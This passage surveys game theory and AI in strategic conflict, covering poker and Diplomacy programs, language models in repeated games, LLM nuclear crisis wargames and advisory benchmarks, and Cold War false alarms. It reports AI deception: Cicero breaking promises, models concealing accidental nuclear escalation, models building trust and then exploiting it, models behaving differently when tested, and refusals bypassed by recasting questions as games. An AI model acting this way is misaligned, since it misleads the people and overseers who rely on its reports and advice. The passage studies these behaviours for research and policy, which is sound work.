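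Poker programs aim at this kind of safety. Many use counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself, keeps a tally of how much more it would have won with each move it did not choose, and then favours the moves with the largest tallies. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, its average strategy approaches an equilibrium. One such program, Libratus, beat four leading professionals in 2017. Wang and colleagues suggest that this method, or relatives of it that work in larger games, may be harder to exploit than KataGo's kind of self-play. (Idealised self-play also converges to an equilibrium, so a proof about the ideal version is not much comfort.)

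The guarantee does not extend to games in which both sides can gain or lose together. In chicken, if A's machine has learned the equilibrium in which B swerves, and B's has learned the one in which A swerves, both go straight and crash. Each machine plays an equilibrium strategy perfectly, but neither has information about which convention the other follows.

Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, is full of this problem. Seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing holds them to their promises. In 2022, Meta's program Cicero played 40 anonymous online games against people and finished in the top 10% of those who had played more than once. It combined a language model, which wrote and read messages, with a planner that predicted what the other players would do. The planner weighed each action *a* roughly as

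P(*a*) ∝ *τ*(*a*) exp(*u*(*a*)/*λ*),

where *τ*(*a*) is how often people choose the action in such a position, *u*(*a*) is its expected value, and *λ* sets how closely to follow human habit. This is the quantal response formula with human custom built in. A planner that ignored *τ* might find moves that were excellent among copies of itself and baffling to an ally in Vienna.

A program that predicts people well is not necessarily trustworthy. Cicero's designers tried to make its messages honest, but critics later found games in which it broke its promises. Such a program can also be exploited, because a rival who knows that it relies on normal human behaviour can behave abnormally. A state would want a missile-defence system that is hard to exploit and a negotiating system that finds workable deals with real people, but success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the other.

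### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

Language models learned mostly from human writing and were not designed to play equilibria or to win at Diplomacy, so they might play as people do, as textbooks recommend, or in some other way. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues (2023) had several of them play short repeated games. OpenAI's GPT-4 did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, which reward self-interest, but after a rival defected once, it never cooperated with that rival again. It did worse in a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places. People often solve this by taking turns, but GPT-4 kept choosing the place it preferred. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

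In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments using the prisoner's dilemma payoffs in the earlier table. Models from OpenAI, Google and, in one tournament, Anthropic played against each other and against simple programs such as tit-for-tat. Strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. The models made nearly 32,000 decisions and wrote a short explanation for each.

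The researchers also varied the chance that a match would end after each round, and told the models that chance. With these payoffs, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the match is at least 50% likely to continue after each round.

| Chance of ending after each round | Can mutual cooperation be an equilibrium? | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated |
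|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | Yes | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | No | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's choices followed the theory closely. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the tournament where cooperation made least sense, and it had disappeared from that tournament by the third phase. In one explanation it noted the 75% chance that the game would end, but cooperated anyway to "foster trust".

The models also differed in how they responded to betrayal. In the tournament with models from all three companies, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in 63% of the rounds after a rival had exploited it. GPT-4o mini did so in 47% and Gemini in 9%. All three cooperated more than 90% of the time overall, because most of their opponents were also willing to cooperate.

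Payne and Alloui-Cros describe these as persistent styles that differ by developer. The evidence is suggestive. An older Google model also cooperated less than an older OpenAI model, and it cooperated less when matches were shorter. But the experiments covered only two small models each from Google and OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and each tournament ran once. Gemini 2.5 Flash can also reason at length before it answers, which GPT-4o mini was not built to do, so that difference may explain part of the contrast between the two companies' models.

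If such styles persist, they could matter a good deal. In Kreps and colleagues' model, a small chance that a rival always returns cooperation is enough to sustain it for most of a long game. A government that knew which model advised its rival could play a few thousand practice games against that model and estimate the chance. It might find that the model reciprocates, or that it cooperates after 63% of betrayals and can be exploited repeatedly. A software update could make either finding out of date. Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated 63% of the time in the longest matches, while the later Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 85% of the time.

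### Guessing what others will guess

In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should pick about 33. A player who expects others to pick 33 should pick 22, and so on down to the equilibrium, where everyone picks 0. Researchers call the number of steps in a player's reasoning the player's level, so the game gives a rough measure of how deeply a player reasons about other players' reasoning.

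Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that a language model's level of reasoning depended on its size and stayed fixed while it played. Teo attributes this to the model recognising the category of game and retrieving a level of reasoning learned in training. The models did not revise their beliefs between rounds or use backward induction.

Teo saw the same rigidity in a public goods game, where players pay into a shared pot that helps everyone but each does best by paying nothing. People's contributions fell over the rounds, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose, whatever the size of the model. If states' advisers behaved like this, cooperation might not unravel at all as a known last round approached. But this would be because the machines were not doing the reasoning that leads players to stop cooperating, and a peace that depended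 on that would be unreliable.

People seem to expect language models to play more rationally than they do. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants played the guessing game for money against ChatGPT and Claude. They chose lower numbers than they did against other people, and more of them chose 0, because they expected the models to reason well. Both models picked 50. The mistake cost the participants nothing, because any number below 50 wins when both rivals pick 50. In other games it would lose them money. Somebody who expects a machine to take the money at the second move of the centipede game will take it at the first, and so give up the chance of a larger sum if the machine would have passed.

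### What happens when the game is familiar

Language models have probably been trained on more text about the prisoner's dilemma than any person has read, so a good score may reflect memory. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that uncertain match lengths and unfamiliar opponents made memorised answers much less useful. This is only partly convincing, because the models' explanations sometimes mention the prisoner's dilemma by name, and defecting when the match is likely to end soon is standard textbook advice. Their stronger evidence is that two models presumably trained on the same textbooks played very differently.

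Disguising the game is a more direct check. *Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (2025) reworded a two-player guessing game so that models would rely less on published analyses. The two-player version is a purer test of logic because the lower number always wins, so a player need not predict the rival. If Teo is right that models retrieve a level for each category of game, disguise should change how they play. That matters for war because a real crisis does not come with a label identifying it as a game of chicken.

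Wording can change the results even when the game stays the same, as it did when Akata and colleagues asked for a prediction. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave every model the same instructions, which makes the comparison fair, but other instructions might have reversed the result. All these results also go out of date quickly. The versions of ChatGPT and Claude that picked 50 were already old when that study appeared, and companies have since released far more capable models than any in the tournaments.

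The evidence is mixed on whether better reasoning makes machines more cooperative. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, the newer models from both companies cooperated more than the older ones when matches were long, and the newer Gemini almost never cooperated when they were very short. Game theory recommends both changes. But Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado found in 2025 that models with built-in reasoning cooperated less than models without it across several economic games, and that groups containing more of them earned less. These findings are compatible if reasoning mainly makes a model more responsive to its own payoff. It would then cooperate when a rival could punish it later, and defect otherwise. This is a guess that fits both findings, and none of these experiments isolates the effect.

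### Language models that read each other's programs

Program equilibrium depends on players reading one another's code, and language models can read and write code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had leading models submit programs instead of moves, in pairs and in evolving populations. Some programs cooperated, some maximised their own payoff, and others were deceptive. Open code alone therefore did not make the models settle on cooperation, although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner think such games could help researchers steer models towards it.

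A language model might also fix the weakness in Tennenholtz's original program, which defects if the rival's text differs by a single space. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters, which estimate what a rival's program will do without a proof or an exact match. Two defence ministries could then write the same rule in different words, and each could still recognise the other's version.

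But an interpreter can be wrong. Suppose each side's program cooperates if its interpreter judges that the other program is a sincere reciprocator, and each interpreter independently misjudges a sincere program 5% of the time. With the usual payoffs, each side averages about 2.95 points, almost as much as with perfect reading. Suppose instead that one side submits a program that always defects but is designed to look sincere, and it fools the other side's interpreter with probability *d*. The program earns 5 points when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, an average of 1 + 4*d*, so deception earns more than sincerity once *d* is above about 49%.

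Even if an interpreter catches nine out of ten ordinary cheats, a rival with a copy of it could do what Wang and colleagues did to KataGo, and keep rewriting the deceptive program until one version worked nearly every time.

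## Experiments with language models in simulated crises

In the prisoner's dilemma, a language model is told what each outcome is worth, but a government in a crisis has to judge what the rival wants, whether a warning is real and how bad a war would be. Since 2024, researchers have put language models in charge of governments in simulated crises, giving them only a written briefing and the rival's past moves. The models often resorted to nuclear weapons, and researchers disagree about whether the models or the games caused this.

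### The first crisis games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models run invented nations. All five escalated in some form, often suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some got into arms races, which in rare cases ended in nuclear use. According to a policy brief on the study from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they rate highly. RLHF may well restrain models, but only one of the five lacked it, so something else about that model could explain the difference.

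*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices changed with the scenario. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) let models answer in their own words and found that rewording the prompt or running it again changed their decisions.

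These models are long out of date, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. But later studies also seldom test people in the same game, and one run of a model may still be a poor predictor of the next.

### A tournament of 21 nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy who also co-wrote the study of prisoner's dilemma tournaments, ran a much more detailed experiment in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had the better nuclear forces and State Beta the larger army. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne says he had the models write out their reasoning because he wanted to know why they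 acted as they did. They produced more than 750,000 words of it.

Both sides went through the same steps in each turn:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its rival's credibility.
2. It predicted the rival's next move.
3. It declared a move, called the signal, and chose a move, called the action. The two did not have to match.
4. The simulation revealed both actions, moved territory towards the side with the more escalatory one, and reduced both sides' forces.

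The models chose from 30 options, adapted from an "escalation ladder" by the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Each option had a score, from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for strategic nuclear war (an attack on the rival's capital and population centres), but the models were given only descriptions in words. A side won outright by gaining a five-point lead in territory. If time ran out, the side with more territory won.

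The simulation also included accidents. Whenever a side chose a nuclear option, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, its action had a 5% to 15% chance of jumping one to three rungs. Only that side learned that the jump was unintended.

These rules favour escalation. A higher rung generally gains more territory than a lower one, whatever the rival does, just as defecting is always the better choice in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Escalating wears down a side's own forces and risks an accident, but a side loses no territory for the civilians it kills. Mutual destruction occurs only if both sides choose strategic nuclear war in the same turn. A side that launches alone can win before its rival can retaliate, so the scoring largely leaves out second-strike capability, the main reason waiting is safe in a real nuclear rivalry. The models did not see the scores,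 but they saw the results of every turn and could learn from them that escalating gained territory.

### How far the models climbed

Payne counted how often each model reached each of four levels of the ladder. The percentages are out of the 14 sides that each model played, counting both sides of its game against itself.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
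| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row covers three cases, only one of them deliberate. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war, the top rung, on the fourth turn of a crisis in which it had been warned in its briefing of an imminent attack. GPT-5.2 never chose that rung, but accidents took it there twice, once after it chose a final warning, one rung below, and once after it chose a campaign of tactical strikes, three rungs below. Going close enough for an accident to start strategic nuclear war is brinkmanship in Schelling's sense, whether or not the model intended it.

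Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games (20 of 21), a figure that press reports and later commentary often repeat. He gives the same share for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, which is much milder, and both figures can be correct. The count of tactical use includes every action scored at 450 or above, and two of those actions are threats against cities that involve no explosion. Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a weapon. If no weapon was used later in any of those games, the share with actual nuclear use would be 17 of 21, or 81%. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75% for tactical use and about half for strategic threats, while Payne gives 95% and 76% of games. The lower figures are probably shares of sides rather than of games, because 32 of the 42 sides reached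 the tactical level and 18 reached the strategic level.

A rate per game also depends on how long the games last. The two sides made 658 moves, about 31 per game. Payne's figures imply that between 4% and 11% of these moves were at the level of tactical use or above. If each move independently had an 8% chance of reaching that level, 93% of games of average length would include at least one such move. The models crossed the nuclear threshold in nearly every game but stayed below it on the great majority of turns. The low rate per move is not very comforting, because a real crisis also involves many decisions and a single nuclear strike would be catastrophic.

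No model chose any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic concession to complete surrender. The most accommodating move they made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of moves. Payne suggests that training may have made the models unable to capitulate, or that they treated every concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that a concession lost territory and gained nothing in return, because the rules gave the sides no way to agree on a settlement. In Fearon's bargaining model there is usually some division of the stakes that both sides prefer to war, but this game had only a winner and a loser.

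### What a deadline changed

Nine of the games had no deadline apart from a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, the side with more territory won. The two kinds of game had very different winners, as the following table shows. It leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
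|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and its rivals gradually took its territory. It escalated to tactical nuclear use or beyond in every game that had a deadline. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", fired a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

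The rise in GPT-5.2's win rate from 0% to 75% is less conclusive than it looks. If deadlines made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The change in its use of nuclear options is stronger evidence. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of the four games without a deadline and in all eight with one, a difference that would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

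But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without, as Payne acknowledges. According to one briefing, whoever struck first would probably survive and hesitation meant annihilation. Another mentioned the nuclear taboo but added that, with the regime facing destruction, "all options must be considered". A model that follows such a briefing may be responding to the stakes rather than the deadline. Separating the two effects would require running the same crisis with and without a deadline.

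The briefing about an imminent attack resembles Schelling's surprise-attack game with a high probability of attack and a large advantage to striking first. Striking is rational under those conditions, so Gemini's launch is not clearly a failure of reasoning. Claude instead began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and it later won the game. It wrote that its intelligence had significant gaps and that a strike based on a mistaken report could start the war it was meant to prevent. A warning officer should likewise consider whether an alarm is mistaken.

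GPT-5.2's behaviour fits the theory of repeated games in one respect: a known last turn removes the reason to keep up a reputation for restraint. But perfect reasoners would have used backward induction and acted earlier, and their rivals would have expected it. In these games restraint often lasted until close to the deadline, and the rivals were unprepared when it ended.

### Reading a rival's record

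The models kept a record of how often their rival's actions had matched its signals. GPT-5.2's actions matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Claude's low-level actions matched 84% of the time, but most of its actions at the level of full nuclear threats or above went further than it had declared. Payne interprets this as building trust while the stakes are low and exploiting it when they rise.

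It is unclear how much the signals could deceive a rival about the current turn, because Payne describes their timing in two ways. In one description, the signals let the sides communicate within a turn. In the other, each side saw its rival's signal only on the following turn, alongside the action the rival had actually taken. If the second description is right, a false signal could damage or improve its sender's reputation but could not lure a rival into a bad move that turn.

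Before each move, the models also forecast what the rival would do. This table gives their errors in points on the ladder's hidden scale.

| | Average error | Overall tendency | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 11% |

These averages are hard to interpret because the rungs are unevenly spaced. All the steps from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war fit within 100 points, the same distance as the single step from threatening cities to a final warning. Payne counts a forecast as exact if it is within 50 points, so a forecast of a diplomatic protest could count as exact even if troops crossed the border.

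The rare large errors caused most of the harm. In one game, Claude was one turn from the deadline and close to total victory. GPT-5.2 had earlier failed to carry out a nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Claude expected at most a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won. In another game, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's record of threatening more than it carried out, and predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into strategic nuclear war.

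Both forecasts drew on accurate records, but GPT-5.2 had built its record when it still had plenty of turns left, and the approaching deadline changed how it acted. A machine that predicts a rival from past behaviour may therefore score well in testing but fail when the rival's incentives change.

Payne also argues that conflict came faster when both sides found each other credible. His evidence is the three games in which a model played itself. The two Claudes rated each other as highly credible, turned to nuclear options on turn 4 and finished the game by turn 7. But the two GPT-5.2s rated each other just as highly and played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two Geminis did not trust each other and turned to nuclear options on the first turn. Three games are too few to establish a general effect, and the outcomes seem to reflect differences between the models more than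 the effects of credibility. The idea is still sound, as the crash between two committed drivers in chicken showed. Credible restraint can also invite aggression, and GPT-5.2's rivals did exploit its restraint.

Threats rarely seemed to work. Rivals de-escalated after 27% of the 285 conditional threats and 25% of the nuclear-level actions. These percentages mean little unless we know how often rivals de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the conditional threats and did not back up many of them, so the 27% mostly reflects how rivals responded to one model's threats.

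### Accidents that nobody admitted

Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The affected model received a message that its escalation was unintended and a prompt to consider telling its rival. No model explicitly disclosed an accident. Several gave reasons why silence would help them, and Gemini's output included a plan to use an accident to look more reckless than it was. The rival models treated the accidents as deliberate.

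This private information is especially dangerous because both sides might have gained if the truth had been believable. But a side that had escalated on purpose could also have claimed an accident, so its rival would have had some reason to doubt the claim. Real governments can offer evidence, for example by recalling aircraft or letting the other side inspect a damaged site. The game's design gave the models no comparable way to prove an accident, which may partly explain why they did not disclose one.

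The models also seem to have known they were taking risks. The chance of an accident was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. The number of accidents implies a rate of about 15% per nuclear-level move, so the models must usually have rated the risk as high and gone ahead anyway.

### Whether models share the nuclear taboo

Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo did little to restrain the models. Claude and Gemini mostly discussed tactical nuclear weapons as one more way to apply pressure. All three treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as significant, but it was the step from limited nuclear use to general destruction that they seldom took. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception, because even when it ordered nuclear strikes, it specified military targets and avoided population centres.

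Payne offers two explanations. Human restraint may depend partly on images of Hiroshima and on fear, which a model does not feel. Or the human taboo may be weaker than it looks, because nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years and no crisis has yet put enough pressure on the taboo to break it. A third possibility is that the models responded to the crisis as a game in which nobody would die. Human players may also feel freer to use nuclear weapons in an abstract game. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites a hypothesis by Emery that people escalate more in highly abstract, computer-assisted wargames because these hide the human suffering. The study therefore gave its models realistic conflicts with morally significant choices of target. Payne did not run his game with people, so it cannot show that the models were less restrained than human players would have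 been.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) uses a crisis that isolates the taboo better. Two fictional nations compete for a resource, but only one has nuclear weapons. If it launches them, it destroys the other and wins. It has no retaliation to fear, so any restraint must come from something else, such as a moral norm in the model's training. Nine models made the decision for the tenth round after an identical history, and only the language of the prompt varied. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Restraint that depends this heavily on language is not much like a taboo. The difference may arise because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons puts more weight on what they did to Hiroshima and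 Nagasaki, but that is a guess.

Touchent also found that several models refused to answer when asked outright whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision appeared as a move in an academic game. These refusals depend on the wording of the request, and a military planner could easily find one that avoids them.

### Asking for advice instead of playing a game

A government is more likely to ask a model for a recommendation than to let it conduct a war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, therefore tested the advice that models give. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied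 which real country had to make the decision and sometimes added sentences that raised the stakes. They asked each of eight models the resulting 9,514 questions five times, shuffling the answer choices.

In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Most of these were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58%. Payne's figure was higher, with at least 4% of moves at the tactical level or above, which suggests that models are more restrained when they advise on a single decision than when they play through a whole crisis. The comparison is rough because only GPT-5.2 was in both studies and Payne's count includes some threats.

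The models gave inconsistent advice. When a model answered the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. A model that gave its most common answer 85% of the time on every question would produce five matching answers about as often (44%). But it would produce at least four matching answers 84% of the time, and the actual figure was 67%. The models were therefore probably consistent on some questions and split almost evenly between answers on others. An official who asks a question only once cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer again.

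The choice of model mattered too. On questions about escalation, 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models differed significantly in their answers, but none did on questions about whether a state should acquire nuclear weapons. A government that switched suppliers might therefore get more aggressive advice in a crisis without having noticed any change in the advice on acquiring nuclear weapons. This is compatible with the evidence that models make correlated errors, because that evidence came from questions with right answers, and nobody knows the right answers to these.

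Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. This may be sensible strategic reasoning, since a weaker state has fewer conventional options, or it may repeat what the training text says about North Korea. The benchmark cannot distinguish the two. If a rival's planners used such a model to predict North Korean behaviour, they might mistake a stereotype for a real threat.

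Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. The alarming briefings in Payne's deadline games may well have had a similar effect, though apparently not on every model.

### Whether the model or the game escalates

Jacquelyn Schneider, one of Rivera's co-authors, summed up her team's experience with language models as "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", referring to an American general known for his aggression. According to The Decoder, she and her team suspect that the training text is the cause, because people who write about international politics focus more on conflict than on crises that subsided. Panda and Reddie give much the same explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026).

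League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the games. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed nations with a border dispute, and let them set their own goals and describe any move they liked. The two sides avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one nation, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, and the sides still avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

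This is a useful counterexample to the idea that language models always escalate, but the evidence is weak. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. If a version ran three times without nuclear use, the true rate of nuclear use could still be as high as 63%. They acknowledge that their game differed from Payne's in at least two ways, having no set goals and no menu, and that they do not know which difference mattered. A better experiment would test all four combinations of goal or no goal and menu or no menu, running each many times. It could also include people, because wargames give human players a strong bias towards action too.

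The training-text explanation and the game explanation may both be partly right. A model might have learned from strategic writing how a determined leader acts, and act that way only when the game gives it a reason to. Payne's briefings made it hard to play a leader with modest aims. In them, backing down would lose allies, and State Beta's leader was described as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, it was partly repeating its brief. Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same briefings and that each kept its style whichever side it played. Those differences show that the briefings were not the only cause, but not how the models would have behaved without them.

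If goals drive escalation, armed forces can't prevent it just by buying a more peaceful model, because real governments have goals and an official who asks a model how to win a dispute gives it a goal too.

### What these games are good for

Matlin and Riedl (2026) argue in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame that relies on language models should inform military planning or policy without an auditable safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe for that use and that outsiders can check. They are particularly concerned about open-ended games in which a model also acts as umpire, because models then decide both what a player attempts and what happens as a result. If the player and the umpire both tend to expect escalation, the game can appear to confirm that expectation even when it is wrong. Payne's game avoids this problem because fixed rules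 decide the outcome of each turn, but those rules include their own assumptions, such as that escalation wins territory.

Other critics focus on realism. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, finds that Payne's abstract scenarios offer limited insight into real escalation and favours concrete scenarios that help people think. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) points out that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne did not use the companies' top models, which a defence ministry presumably would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced the models he used, and newer ones might be more careful, or better at seeing that the rules reward escalation. Even with better scenarios, a model may respond differently when it is being tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested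 for alignment* (2026) says. Its behaviour in any test it can recognise would then be a doubtful guide to its behaviour in use.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, avoided the artificial rules by asking models about a real war, the Middle East conflict that began in late February 2026, after the models' training had ended. At 11 points in the first days of the war, they gave the models only the news available at the time and asked 42 questions whose answers could later be checked. The models reasoned well about economics, supplies and military constraints, and some anticipated escalation before the fighting began. They were less reliable about political signals and leaders' intentions, and at first they expected the war to be contained quickly. In the terms of Fearon's model, they seem to judge strength better than resolve, which matters most when a leader is deciding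 how far to push a rival. However, the study covers only one war and did not ask the models to make decisions.

Payne defends simulation as a way to explore crises that nobody could stage with real governments, provided that researchers first work out where models reason like people and where they do not. He accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. Matlin and Riedl also see a use for wargames, as stress tests of the models themselves. This more modest use needs much less realism. A game would have to resemble real crises closely to predict how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in one, but a single reasonable scenario in which the model isn't restrained is enough to disprove a claim that it always is. An official who had watched GPT-5.2 play only open-ended games would probably have called it too timid, but its eight games with a deadline showed that it wasn't.

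## Case records of false warnings and weapons accidents

The language models in Payne's crisis games could misread a rival without anyone dying, but Cold War officers on both sides had to decide whether real warning systems were showing a real attack. They rejected all of the false alarms described here. A human in the loop does not always catch a machine's mistakes, although many people conclude from these cases that one will. Humans were also in the loop when American forces shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and two friendly jets in 2003.

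### A simulated attack on live screens

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, ran an underground centre in Colorado that collected satellite and radar data. NORAD sent its analysis to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles. On the morning of 9 November 1979, screens at all three showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, puts the number of missiles shown at 1,400.

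The attack was a simulation that NORAD was using to test its computers. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) repeats this. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) calls that story a distortion. Test software had somehow moved into the live display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure.

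*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's written explanation to President Jimmy Carter. SAC and the Pentagon received some data directly from the sensors as well as through NORAD. The satellites and radars were working and detected no missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way from submarines. Officers noticed such inconsistencies within a minute and conclusively rejected the alarm in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack.

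Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off. The president was not aboard. Wright says that bomber crews also went to their planes, but according to Brown's memo, no American nuclear forces went on higher alert.

Wright adds that low tension made officers sceptical from the start. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan the following month, and the same display would then have been harder to dismiss because an attack would already have seemed more likely. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that a Soviet missile test at the same moment could also have made the alarm more dangerous. This worry is realistic, since a Soviet submarine exercise in March 1980 included a launch that at first seemed to threaten the United States.

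NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for tests, but the request failed for lack of money. A separate test site later cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO.

### Zeros that became twos

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC still ordered bomber crews to start their engines so the planes could escape if necessary. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines.

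The officers rejected the alarm within minutes. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), the officers did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks.

NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff did not notice because they had no display of what they were sending. Three days later they ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and bomber crews had to start their engines again. NORAD then changed the test message so it no longer resembled a warning.

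People did not control every consequence of the first alarm. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat. The officers seemed confused while they searched for the fault, and Hart and Goldwater also asked whether they could have handled a real attack that began amid stray data. An officer who gets used to dismissing warnings from a faulty machine may also dismiss a real one.

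### Petrov's decision

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge at the satellites' control centre near Moscow. The British policy institute Chatham House, which relies mainly on his later interviews, estimates that there were eight to 15 minutes to check the reports.

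Petrov had much less independent evidence than the Americans. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating, and readings from other satellites in the same system agreed with it. Bad weather prevented visual confirmation. Ground radar showed nothing, but Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that radar would not have detected missiles until minutes later, so this was at first only weak evidence against an attack.

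He therefore relied on his knowledge of the system and his beliefs about the enemy. The satellites had entered service in a hurry, and the perfect reliability rating seemed suspicious. He also thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and come from more than one base. He reported a false alarm, although he later said he had put the odds at 50/50. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting onto the satellites' sensors.

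It was a good decision, but by his own account it was a guess. His argument about numbers would have failed in November 1979, when the screens showed the kind of massive attack he would have expected.

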